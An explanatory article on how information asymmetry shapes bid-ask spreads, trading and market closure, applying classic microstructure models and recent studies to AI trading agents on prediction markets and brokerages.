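# How AI agents with unequal information price, trade and withdraw in markets

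## Traders who know more and traders who know less

Market microstructure is the branch of finance that studies how trades happen and how they move prices. Much of its theory starts from the fact that some traders know more than others. Economists developed this theory from the 1970s onwards with human dealers on stock exchanges in mind. Software now does a growing share of the trading, and some of that software consists of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. An agent can also know more than the agent it trades with, and the theory helps work out who then loses money and how the rest of the market responds.

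### One trade

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out depending on an event, such as one that pays 1 dollar if a regulator approves a certain drug this week and nothing if it does not. A price of 50 cents means, roughly, that traders put the chance of approval at one half. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Here, the market maker's agent posts a bid (its buying price) of 48 cents and an ask (its selling price) of 52 cents. The 4-cent gap is the spread. At ten o'clock the regulator publishes its approval. Another trader's agent, which checks the regulator's website every few seconds, buys 100 contracts at 52 cents a moment later. It pays 52 dollars and will collect 100, so the market maker loses 48 dollars.

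These offers sit in an order book, the exchange's list of every standing offer to buy or sell, with its price and quantity. A trader whose offer waits in the book is a maker, and a trader who accepts a waiting offer is a taker. On most exchanges anyone can be either. A market maker is a maker who keeps offers to both buy and sell in the book all day.

The market maker's agent couldn't see who was buying, but it could have learned something from the fact that someone was. Suppose 100 takers each trade one contract while the quote stands, and four of them have read the regulator's notice. The other 96 trade for unrelated reasons, 48 buying and 48 selling. If the regulator approved the drug, the four readers buy too, making 52 buyers and 48 sellers. If it refused, they sell, making 48 buyers and 52 sellers. A buyer is therefore a little more likely to appear if the drug was approved, in which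 case the contract is worth a dollar and selling it for 52 cents was a mistake. Likewise, a seller is a little more likely to appear if the drug was refused. Either way, a trade is slight evidence that the contract will settle against whoever posted the price.

Economists call it adverse selection when the traders who accept an offer tend to be the ones it was a mistake to trade with. Treynor (1981) observed in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* that the trader on the other side comes from a much smaller group than all investors, those who have a reason to trade, though people naturally imagine a random draw from everyone. Treynor thought the resulting cost was much larger than commissions and taxes.

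A real case from this year followed the same pattern. Traders on Kalshi, a US prediction market, exchanged 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in the week before Kalshi settled the question. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) recount in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that a stepson of Bezos had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity brothers traded on the information. They bought NO, which is equivalent to selling YES, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. The answer was no, so whoever took the other side of the earliest of those trades lost the roughly 70 cents they had paid per contract.

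### Who pays for the losses

A market maker who traded only with better-informed traders would give up. The standard account of why market makers don't give up comes from a three-page article that Jack Treynor published in the *Financial Analysts Journal* in 1971 under the pen name Walter Bagehot. The journal later ran it under his own name as *The Only Game in Town* (Treynor, 1995). *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) quotes its observation that a market maker loses to people who trade on information and has to win back more than that from people who trade because they need cash or want to invest. Widening the spread between the market maker's buying and selling prices cuts the losses and raises the gains.

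In the drug contract example, the market maker only breaks even. The 48 uninformed buyers pay 52 cents and the 48 uninformed sellers receive 48, so it earns 4 cents on each pair, or $1.92 in all. It loses 48 cents to each of the four readers, which is also $1.92. At this spread, it takes 24 uninformed traders to cover the loss to one reader. If a reader replaced one of the uninformed traders, the market maker would earn $1.90 and lose $2.40. It could then widen its quotes to 46 and 54 cents, earning $3.80 and losing $2.30, provided that all 95 uninformed traders still traded at the worse prices. The uninformed traders fund the readers' profits through the market maker, although the two groups never trade directly.

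*The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022), a teaching summary of the 1971 article, divides uninformed traders into liquidity traders, who trade for ordinary investment purposes, and noise traders, who wrongly think they have special information. The market maker gains from both. An AI agent that searches the web for an hour and trades on what it finds is a noise trader if the price already reflects all of it.

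Trading data partly support Bagehot's account, in which market makers cover their losses to informed traders with gains from everyone else. Bartlett and O'Hara examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, where makers' profits can be calculated directly because each record shows which side was the taker and each contract settles at exactly 1 dollar or zero. In markets about a single person or company, where they measured the most informed trading, makers still earned 1.91 cents per contract, so gains from other traders did cover the losses. But much of the money came from a source Bagehot did not consider. Takers in these markets systematically overpay for YES, and makers who hold the opposite position until the event settles collect the difference.

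### Three ways to know more

An informed trader knows something about an asset's value that the current price does not reflect. An agent can become informed by having better facts, reacting faster, or reasoning better from facts that everyone has.

The fraternity brothers knew where Bezos planned to spend Sunday, which the market maker could not have worked out with any amount of computing power.

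The agent watching the regulator's website had no private information. Anyone could read the notice, and the agent profited only because it acted before the market maker's agent changed its quote. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) describes a posted quote as an option written by the maker, which others can exercise when the outside price has moved far enough, before the maker can withdraw it. The paper notes that this advantage exists even when the new price is public, because it comes from being able to act on the change while the old quote still stands.

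Better reasoning is the least tangible of the three and the most specific to language models. Two agents may download the same 300-page trial report, but only one notices that the benefit disappears when patients who dropped out are included. That agent now knows something about the contract that the price may not reflect, even though it has no secret document. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985), the paper behind the standard model of the spread, calls its informed traders "insiders" but allows that they may simply be people who are unusually skilled at using public information.

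The market maker's loss is the same in all three cases, but the remedy differs. Updating quotes more often helps against fast traders but does almost nothing against the fraternity. Declining to trade with suspicious counterparties could help against either on venues that allow it, which open order books generally don't.

Informed trading includes illegal insider trading, but Bartlett and O'Hara also count trading on one's own research. A market maker loses as much to a diligent reader of court filings as to an insider. Whether the trading is illegal depends on how the trader got the information and what duties came with it. Bartlett and O'Hara report that Kalshi has penalised a candidate for office for betting on the contest he was running in, and a media worker for trading on material that was not yet public. In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi,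 issued its first advisory on insider trading in prediction markets.

Pure arbitrage means buying and selling the same thing at two prices at once. If one exchange sells YES at 52 cents and another sells NO at 45, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents and collects a dollar whatever the regulator decides, so the trader needs no view on the drug. Arbitrage is harder to distinguish from informed trading when one of the prices is out of date, because the arbitrageur is then a faster trader profiting from a slower one. Adadurov and colleagues model such arbitrageurs as the informed side.

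Bargaining skill is the ability to get a better price from a counterpart without knowing more about what the item is worth. It matters a great deal when agents negotiate one to one, as they did in Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, but it is of little use in an order book, where a taker can only accept the posted price or decline it.

### Where AI agents trade in 2026

Market making suits software well because the job consists of adjusting two prices all day. Some of that software is simple. The pools that Adadurov and colleagues studied between June and August 2026, which trade a dollar-linked token against the cryptocurrency ether, set their prices by a fixed formula and update them only when somebody trades. A quote can therefore stay unchanged for about twelve seconds after the price has moved elsewhere. Other automated traders learn. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) assumes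 that a growing share of traders are automated and increasingly autonomous. To measure what they do, it trains agents on different objectives, then estimates from market data how intensely each type would be trading. These estimates are inferred from price patterns and are not a direct count of the agents in the market.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a finding by Sheng and colleagues that hedge funds that adopt generative AI earn abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds that don't. Early adopters may have been better run to begin with, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

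*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the prediction market Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, with a fresh decision every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, a rival exchange, but they started there four weeks later and could choose any market, whereas on Kalshi they had a set list. The amount of web research a model did was not correlated with its results. These agents mostly look like Brigida's noise traders, though six accounts over two months is a small sample and stronger models have come out since.

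Customers of the investing app Public can also use AI agents to trade on Kalshi. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the customer describes a strategy, the AI turns it into rules, and the rules run as fixed code once the customer approves them. This keeps the agent from improvising, but also from reacting to anything the rules leave out. An agent with a rule to buy at 40 cents will buy on an ordinary dip, and it will also buy when another trader has just learned that the contract is worth only 10 cents.

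On May 27, in the largest rollout of trading agents so far, the brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The agent can spend only the money in that account. The launch version covered only shares, and the company warns in its disclosures that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. These uses would include looking up a price, although Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes them as transactions. Robinhood also introduced agents inside its app in September, with approval of each trade switched on by default. According to Roberts, eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect agents too.

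Robinhood will also sell these agents data, including satellite imagery for 10 dollars a month and a feed of unusual options activity for 30. This data seems unlikely to count as better facts in the sense above, because professional traders have probably already priced in anything that any customer can rent for 10 dollars a month.

### Shared models and tiers of ability

Human traders make their mistakes more or less separately, but AI agents may make the same ones because many of them are copies of one model. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives connection instructions for only a handful of products, including Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, so a few models may be behind the accounts of many thousands of customers. Roberts raises the possibility that agents will confer and move into or out of an asset together. They could also do this without conferring, if they read the same headline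 in the same way.

The drug contract shows how this affects a market maker. In the earlier example, it broke even because the 96 uninformed takers split evenly. Suppose instead that all 96 are agents on the same model, read the same misleading article, and buy. The market maker still breaks even on average, but it now loses $48 if the regulator approved the drug and gains $48 if the regulator refused, instead of ending at zero either way. It also loses its best clue, because it cannot tell whether 96 purchases in a row reflect 96 opinions or one. How much this happens in practice will depend on how much customers' instructions differ. An instruction like "buy $200 of Ford stock" leaves a model little room for an opinion.

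Models also come in tiers. Customers can choose which model runs their Robinhood in-app agent, and in the demonstration Roberts saw, the options included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Luna, the lower-end option, is free until the end of the year, while the others cost money for every use. Customers can therefore choose a weaker trading agent to save money, whereas people don't usually choose their own trading ability.

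There is some evidence that the choice of model matters. Galanis had language-model agents trade in 1,772 experimental prediction markets, three agents to a market, after giving each one a private piece of the answer. An agent's profit rose with its model's score on a general index of ability and fell as the group's average score went up. Making money in a real market is harder than beating two other agents, because the price already reflects what everyone else has worked out. The six models that lost money on Kalshi were all close to the best available at the time.

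## The bid-ask spread as protection against better-informed traders

The market maker in the drug contract example began with a spread and then checked whether it covered the losses to informed traders. In 1985, Glosten and Milgrom instead started with who was trading and derived the spread a market maker would have to charge. Their market maker needs a gap between its buying and selling prices even though it has no costs, does not mind risk and expects to earn nothing.

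### Deriving the quotes

Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability, and everyone learns which at the end of the day. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells a single share. A fraction m of them are informed. They already know the value, so they buy if it is $110 and sell if it is $90. The others buy or sell at random. The market maker knows m but cannot tell whether a given trader is informed.

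Call the ask A. The next arrival is an informed buyer with probability m/2, because the trader has to be informed and the value has to be $110. The market maker then loses 110 − A. The next arrival is an uninformed buyer with probability (1 − m)/2. An uninformed purchase says nothing about the value, so the share is worth $100 on average and the market maker gains A − 100. The halves cancel, and the market maker breaks even when

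m × (110 − A) = (1 − m) × (A − 100)

which simplifies to A = 100 + 10m. The same reasoning for sellers gives a bid of 100 − 10m. The spread is therefore 20m, and Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom*, gives the general rule: with equal odds, the spread is the informed share times the gap between the two possible values.

With m = 0.2, the quotes are $98 and $102. On average, out of 100 arrivals, the market maker loses $8 to each of 10 informed buyers and gains $2 from each of 40 uninformed buyers, so its $80 loss and $80 gain cancel out.

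Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same ask. If the share is worth $110, 60 of every 100 arriving traders buy (20 informed and 40 uninformed). If it is worth $90, only the 40 uninformed traders do. A purchase is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so one purchase raises the probability that the share is worth $110 from 50% to 60%. The share is then worth 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102 on average, which equals the ask. The market maker has no reason to regret the sale afterwards, because the price already allowed for somebody wanting to buy.

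### How a run of trades moves the price

After that first purchase, the market maker values the share at $102. A second purchase would multiply the odds by 1.5 again, to 2.25 to 1, which would raise the probability of $110 to about 0.69 and the value of the share to $103.85. A sale would return the odds to even and the value to $100. The market maker therefore sets its new bid at $100 and its new ask at $103.85. Each purchase multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each sale divides them by 1.5, so the quotes depend only on the excess of purchases over sales.

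| Purchases minus sales so far | Probability of $110 | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $98.00 | $102.00 | $4.0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | $100.00 | $103.85 | $3.8 |
| 2 | 0.69 | $102.00 | $105.43 | $3.4 |
| 5 | 0.88 | $106.70 | $108.39 | $1.7 |
| 10 | 0.98 | $109.49 | $109.77 | $0.3 |

The spread shrinks toward the last row because the market maker has less left to learn. If the share is worth $110, purchases exceed sales by an average of 20 in every 100 trades, so it takes 50 trades on average to reach that row. The first trade has a 40% chance of being a sale, which moves the market maker's estimate away from $110.

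Glosten and Milgrom showed that doubling a small informed share roughly doubles the opening spread but cuts the number of trades the price needs to approach the true value to about a quarter. With m = 0.1, the opening spread is only $2, but the price needs about 200 trades to get as close to $110 as it got in 50 trades with m = 0.2. A larger informed share therefore makes trading cost more at first and less later.

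*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) reports simulations in which market makers' profits tended to rise with the share of informed traders. When few traders were informed, the price strayed far from the true value and then reversed, and market makers who could not unwind their positions in time lost money. Glosten and Milgrom's market maker avoids this problem only because the model lets it hold any number of shares at no cost.

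### When both sides are AI agents

The derivation assumes that each trade is for one share and that market makers know m, update correctly after every trade, and compete until they break even.

Glosten and Milgrom do not model the competition between market makers. They argue that if one asks $103, a rival will ask slightly less, and so on down to $102. AI market makers may not fit this assumption better than people did, even though software can undercut a rival in milliseconds, because an algorithm has to discover that undercutting is profitable. Galanis cites experiments by Colliard and colleagues in which algorithmic market makers struggled to learn competitive prices.

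The one-share rule keeps the size of an order from carrying information. An agent can easily split an order for 10,000 shares into 10,000 one-share orders. Each order follows the rule, but the model doesn't fit this case because the market maker would treat one trader's decision as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence.

Copies of one model, as in the drug contract example, cause the same problem when the market maker updates its estimate. Five purchases in a row raise the estimate from $100 to $107.67, but if all five reflect a single opinion, the right estimate is $102. Glosten and Milgrom allow orders to bunch, provided the market maker knows the pattern of bunching, which anonymous orders don't reveal.

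To update correctly, the market maker must also know whether each trade was a buy or a sell. Nakamura studies exchanges that protect privacy by revealing only a noisy signal of this. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, a market maker who uses it to set prices narrows the spread in the example from $4 to $3.20 and loses an average of 40 cents per trade.

The most doubtful of the four assumptions is that the market maker knows the informed share, m. In the example, its expected profit per trade is $10 times the difference between the m it assumes and the true m. A market maker that assumes 0.2 when the truth is 0.3 loses an average of $1 per trade. One that assumes 0.3 when the truth is 0.2 would earn an average of $1 per trade, but a rival with a better estimate will offer tighter quotes and take the business. Among market makers with different estimates, the one that most underestimates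 m has the tightest quotes and gets the trades.

A specialist, the designated market maker for a stock on the New York Stock Exchange, could plausibly have learned to estimate m well over years of handling the same stock. AI agents make m less stable. Galanis notes that language models are updated almost quarterly. Several laboratories release models on their own schedules, so some part of the trading population may change every few weeks. When a customer switches an agent to a stronger model, its orders look the same as before.

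A market maker can estimate m from how prices move after its trades. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026) proposes counting a trade as informed if the price moves by more than a threshold over a set period afterward. The estimate is the running share of trades counted this way, blended with an initial guess. The count will include some uninformed trades that happened to precede large price moves, but suppose that it is perfect.

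Suppose the market maker has recorded 1,000 trades, 200 of them informed, when a new model raises the true share of informed trades from 0.2 to 0.3. After another 1,000 trades, its estimate has risen only to 0.25, and it has lost about $690. If it counted only the last 100 trades, it would catch up ten times faster, but chance alone would typically move its estimate by four or five percentage points, an error worth 40 to 50 cents per trade.

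So a market maker can know roughly what m was last month, but it can't work out from trades alone what m is in the week after a release. But if the new model is public, the market maker can run it too and use the model's reading of the news in its own quotes. A public release therefore raises m only to the extent that takers upgrade before market makers do. This defence doesn't work against traders who have private facts or a model that nobody else can use.

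### What else the spread pays for

Real market makers also pay for clearing and technology, and they bear inventory risk, the chance that the price falls while they hold shares or rises while they are short. This risk exists even if nobody in the market is informed.

*Axiomatic Market Making* (Feys, 2025) derives a quoting rule in which the half-spread, the distance from the middle price to either quote, is the sum of an inventory part and an adverse-selection part proportional to the informed share. The market maker's current holdings shift both quotes without changing the distance between them. With too many shares on hand, the market maker in the example might move its quotes from $98 and $102 to $97.50 and $101.50, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. Frequent trading shrinks the inventory part, because the next trader who might take the shares arrives sooner, but it doesn't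 reduce the adverse-selection part. Even the busiest market therefore has a minimum spread set by how informed its traders are.

The part of the spread that covers the market maker's expenses reverses on average after a trade, while the part that covers adverse selection stays in the price. If nobody is informed and the market maker charges $2 per trade to cover its expenses, trades happen at $98 or $102 at random, so the average price after a purchase at $102 is $100. In the earlier example with m = 0.2, the next trade after a purchase at $102 is another purchase at $103.85 with probability 0.52 or a sale at $100 with probability 0.48, so the average price remains $102.

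Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, used this difference to split the spread in real data. In their model, each trade permanently changes the underlying value by an amount proportional to the trade's size, and the transaction price adds a fixed temporary charge to that value. They estimated the model on 800 consecutive transactions in each of 20 New York Stock Exchange stocks, starting in December 1981, and tested a simpler version on 250 stocks.

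The records didn't show which trades were purchases and which were sales, so Glosten and Harris considered every possible sequence of the two and weighted each by how well it explained the observed prices. Price reversals give most of the identifying information. Because the exchange quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, they also had to account for reversals caused by rounding.

The average temporary charge was 2.4 cents per share, and the permanent effect was 1.3 cents per share for every thousand shares traded. Buying and then selling 1,000 shares cost about 7.5 cents a share, roughly a third of which was adverse selection. Larger orders cost more per share because they seemed more likely to come from informed traders. For 10,000 shares, the cost was about 31 cents a share, and adverse selection made up about 85% of it.

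Roughly as the theory predicts, the adverse-selection part of the spread was smaller in companies with many outside shareholders, whose trading is mostly uninformed. It was larger where insiders owned more of the company, though this result was statistically weak. In 8 of the first 20 stocks, the permanent effect was too small to distinguish from zero with confidence. Glosten and Harris did not find this troubling, because adverse selection need not be a serious problem in every stock.

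### What algorithms did to spreads and prices

When the records include quotes, researchers can split the spread more directly. If a buyer pays $102 when the middle price is $100, the effective half-spread is $2. If the middle price is $101.50 five minutes later, the price impact is $1.50, and the market maker keeps the remaining 50 cents, called the realised spread.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, applied this method to a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Clerks typed in the exchange's best prices by hand until 2003, when software began publishing a new quote whenever the order book changed. The exchange switched different stocks on different dates between January and May that year, so the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not. Electronic messages rose by about half in the most active stocks,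 which they took as a sign of more algorithmic trading.

In the largest fifth of the 1,082 stocks, the quoted half-spread fell by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), roughly a tenth of its usual size, and the effective half-spread fell by 0.17. Price impact fell sharply while the realised spread rose, so market makers were keeping more per trade. This doesn't support the explanation that spreads narrowed simply because machines were cheaper than people. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that algorithms were better at cancelling outdated quotes before an informed trader could trade against them. In the 1985 model, this corresponds to a smaller share of informed trades reaching the quotes.

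The higher realised spread fits poorly with the assumption that market makers break even. The researchers suggest that the first algorithms faced little competition because good ones took time to build. They found no significant effect in smaller stocks, though the test was weaker there. The evidence that algorithms caused spreads to narrow therefore comes from large stocks on one exchange during a few months of 2003.

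The version published in 2011 adds that trades contributed less to price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices. Quotes could move on public news before anyone traded on it.

In *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013) studied 26 high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast software to trade many times a day and hold positions briefly. They used Nasdaq records for 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009 that identify when these firms were on either side of a trade. When the firms accepted other traders' quotes, they bought ahead of lasting price rises, sold ahead of lasting falls, and traded against temporary pricing errors. Their trading predicted price changes about three or four seconds ahead.

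The same firms lost to better-informed traders when their own quotes were waiting in the book, although the spread and exchange rebates more than covered those losses. A high-frequency firm can therefore trade on better information and lose to better-informed traders within the same minute. The journal version (2014) reports that the firms helped make prices more accurate on the most volatile days too. The benefit to anyone else is less clear. Getting news into a price three seconds sooner matters a great deal to traders with standing quotes, but very little to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

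Getting information into prices quickly is also different from finding it. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, Weller (2018) examined 54,879 stock-quarters, each one company's stock in one quarter. Suppose a stock rises 10% between a month before its earnings announcement and just after it. If 7 points of that rise came before the announcement, traders had worked out more of the news in advance than if only 2 did. Weller found that the amount of information in prices before announcements fell by 9% to 13% for each standard deviation (a typical difference from the average) of additional algorithmic trading.

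The likely reason is that research pays only if the researcher can buy before the price moves. An algorithm that spots the first few orders and trades ahead of the rest takes part of the profit, so people do less research. This is compatible with the finding by Brogaard and colleagues, because algorithms can make prices reflect what traders know sooner while also reducing how much traders learn.

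Weller's result may arise because algorithms prefer stocks that people already research less. *Tick Size Tolls* helps address this concern by using an experiment in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission randomly chose stocks for a larger tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Algorithmic trading fell in those stocks. Their prices before announcements predicted earnings better, and more people visited the commission's website to read the companies' filings. The random selection makes reverse causation hard to believe, though a larger tick may also affect trading in other ways.

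Later work suggests that the effect of algorithmic trading depends on which side of the trade the algorithm takes. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) used Nasdaq's labelled data to train a model to recognise high-frequency trading from public data. They then applied it to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023, measuring two kinds of activity separately.

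| One standard deviation more high-frequency trading as | Information acquired before announcements | Quoted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Takers | 18% lower | 38% higher |
| Makers | 9% higher | 28% lower |

Weller's measures mostly pick up the takers, which explains the discouraging overall result. Ibikunle and colleagues ask readers to rely on the direction and relative size of these figures rather than treat them as precise causal effects. Even so, the pattern is what the 1985 model would predict, with fast takers adding to adverse selection, fast makers avoiding it, and cheaper trading making research more profitable.

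Language models may also discourage investors from using private information, even when the models don't trade quickly. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares an investor who visits a supplier and finds unexpectedly strong orders with one whose AI finds a subtle pattern in public reports. Both can profit, but only the first brings a new fact to the market. As an investor's AI gets better at forecasting from public records, a private clue changes the forecast less, so the investor trades less on it and the price reflects less of it.

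In Shimao's model, prices reveal private news about 16% less precisely once some investors adopt more advanced AI and everyone retrains on the new prices. Prices also become more useful to people with weak tools, because they reflect analysis those people couldn't do themselves. As adoption spread in simulated markets of neural networks, seeing the price improved a limited forecaster's predictions by 12.4% more than before, and an advanced forecaster's by 6.8% less.

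There is a little direct evidence from language models. Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data on 50 company-quarters and changed only a hypothetical private estimate of earnings. The newer model's forecast moved about 6% less in response. The difference is small, and neither model was trading.

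## What uninformed traders pay for, and when a market closes

In the share example with one informed trader in five, each uninformed trader loses $2 on average, which the market maker passes on to the informed traders. If all the uninformed traders stopped trading, the market maker would have to bid $90 and ask $110 to avoid a loss, and nobody gains by trading at those prices.

Uninformed traders can have reasons to trade despite losing $2 a share. A family might sell shares to pay a tuition bill due this week, a pension fund has to invest its members' monthly contributions, and an investor with too much money in one company might sell some shares to spread the risk. Each values trading today at more than $2 a share, so the loss works like a fee. A market needs enough traders like these because, in theory, people who trade only on information will not trade with each other.

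### Why information alone is not a reason to trade

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) imagine a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They prove that, under four assumptions, the trader can't profit by speculating on the report, because nobody will take the other side of the trade.

Their theorem assumes that everyone has already finished trading for ordinary reasons. Farmers, for example, have sold as much of the harvest in advance as they want to, and bakers have locked in their flour prices. The allocation is then Pareto-optimal, meaning that no further exchange could help one trader without hurting another.

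The traders also have to agree on how to interpret evidence, and none of them may enjoy risk for its own sake. They can disagree about how likely a good harvest is, but they must agree on how probable a particular report would be if the harvest were good and if it were bad.

The last assumption is the most demanding. When a trade takes place, it must be common knowledge that everyone involved finds it acceptable, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

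The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that after the private reports arrive, it is common knowledge that the traders all want a particular exchange. Then they could have agreed beforehand to make that exchange whenever those circumstances came up, and the agreement would have left them better off. But they had already made every mutually beneficial exchange, so this one cannot exist. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

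Milgrom and Stokey's example shows how much reasoning the last assumption requires. Two traders, A and B, consider a bet on a contract. B pays A a dollar if it settles YES, and A pays B a dollar if it settles NO. One of five signals occurs first, and each trader gets only partial information about which one. The table shows what happens in 100 typical cases.

| Signal | Cases settling YES | Cases settling NO | What A learns | What B learns |
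|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. A knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, and 20 of the 30 cases with those signals settle YES. B knows only that it is 2 or 3, and 20 of those 30 cases settle NO. Both expect to gain 33 cents, so they bet, although the true odds at signal 3 are even.

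One extra step of reasoning doesn't help A. A may ask whether B would still accept if the signal were 4. B would then know only that the signal was 4 or 5, and 25 of those 45 cases settle NO, so B would accept. A therefore seems to learn nothing from B's acceptance.

Now suppose both traders work through what the other's acceptance reveals. At signal 1, B knows that YES is likely and refuses. So if A has learned "1 or 2" and B accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for A, and A should refuse. Similarly, A refuses at signal 5, so B should refuse after learning "4 or 5". Both would then accept only at signal 3, where the odds are even and the bet is worth nothing, so anyone even slightly averse to risk would decline it. If only B does this reasoning and A bets naively, A loses an average of 33 cents on every bet B accepts.

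Trading volumes in real markets are enormous, so at least one of the assumptions must usually fail. Uninformed traders exist because people have unmet needs. People also stop reasoning early, or read the same evidence differently. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) proves that when traders start from different beliefs, some combinations of beliefs allow trade unless traders can verify enough about the asset's value.

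Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, propose a cause specific to machines. In their model, each agent commits to an endlessly repeating sequence of moves, and more computing power means a longer cycle. For example, two agents might play matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If their cycles are equally long, either agent could gain by lining its sequence up against the other's, so at least one always wants to change. If the lengths differ by one, neither can keep its sequence lined up against the other's, and the two can settle. Li and Deng count any failure to settle as trade, but nobody in the model exchanges an asset. The result is better evidence about whether a market of identical agents would be stable than about whether any of them would buy.

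### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Milgrom and Stokey ended by asking why anyone would gather information if it brings no profit. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, had already argued that a market could not last if its prices revealed everything researchers know. Each researcher could stop paying for research and learn the same information from the price. But if everyone stopped, the price would reveal nothing and anyone who did research would profit, so that situation would not last either.

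Their model avoids this problem by adding noise to the price. Traders can discover part of an asset's return by paying for research, but nobody can discover the rest. Those who pay buy when the news is good and push the price up. Other traders try to infer the news from the price, but the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may reflect good news or a temporary shortage. The informed traders therefore keep part of their advantage, and just enough traders pay for research that those who pay and those who don't are equally well off.

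The model gives a formula for how much the price misses. The share of the discoverable part that the price fails to reflect is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of research, and n compares the uncertainty that research can resolve with the uncertainty that it can't. If n is 1 and 2ac is 0.1, the price misses 10.5%. Halving the cost of research reduces this to 5.1%.

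The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because more random trading makes research more profitable, so more traders do it, and the price ends up exactly as accurate as before. The losses of uninformed traders therefore pay for research as well as for the convenience of trading today.

By this logic, AI agents that can read a company's filings for a few dollars should make prices more accurate. But Grossman and Stiglitz also predict that a market becomes thin when nearly everybody is informed, because traders with the same knowledge have little reason to trade with each other. In their model this happens before research becomes free, since below a certain positive cost every trader buys the information and no uninformed traders are left.

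### How a market closes

The earlier examples assumed that uninformed traders would pay any spread. Suppose instead that 80 uninformed traders want to trade, and that half of them will accept a half-spread of up to $3 and the other half up to $4.50. The share is still worth $90 or $110, and the market maker still breaks even at a half-spread of $10 times the fraction of traders who are informed.

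| Informed agents | Uninformed traders | Half-spread needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 80 | $2.98 | Everyone stays |
| 36 | 80 | $3.10 | The 40 less tolerant traders leave |
| 36 | 40 | $4.74 | The other 40 leave |
| 36 | 0 | $10.00 | Nobody trades |

Adding two informed agents raises the half-spread by only 12 cents but closes the market. Adding one would also have closed it, because the half-spread must be $3.04 with 35 informed agents. The 40 more tolerant traders would have paid $3.10, but they leave because the informed trading is concentrated on them once the others have left. Markets for goods whose quality only the seller knows can unravel in the same way.

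The informed agents also lose when the market closes. With 34 of them in the market, each gains about $7 a share, and closure ends those gains. But none has a reason to hold back, because it would give up its own $7 to protect everyone else's.

The example assumes that the informed agents never leave. If they have to pay for research on each share they trade, some will leave as a wider spread cuts their profit. At a research cost of $7 a share, the market will support at most 34 agents. At $6.50, the less tolerant traders and some of the informed agents leave, and a smaller market remains with 21 informed agents, 40 uninformed traders and a half-spread of $3.44. The market closes completely only when research costs less than about $5.50. Agents whose information costs nothing, like the fraternity brothers who heard about the Bezos family's plans, have no such reason to leave.

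A closed market can be hard to reopen. If the number of informed agents fell back to 34, a market maker could break even by quoting $2.98, provided that all 80 uninformed traders returned. If only the more tolerant half returned, it would need to quote $4.59, and they would leave again. The market maker also has no recent trades to show it that the number of informed agents has fallen.

Monopoly power delays a market's closure but doesn't prevent it. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, the economist Hyun Song Shin showed in 1991 that a bookmaker with no competitors can shade the odds to protect itself from bettors with inside information, but still withdraws when there are enough of them.

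### Who pays on Kalshi

Kalshi is a good place to look for unravelling, because some of its markets are far more prone to informed trading than others. Bartlett and O'Hara examined 41.6 million trades made in 478,167 Kalshi markets between July 2021 and March 2026. Their single-name markets concern one company or person, such as whether Tesla will meet a delivery target. Their broad-based markets concern things like inflation or the level of the S&P 500, where no small group is likely to know the answer. Only 15,516 of the markets are single-name, and they account for about 3 million of the trades.

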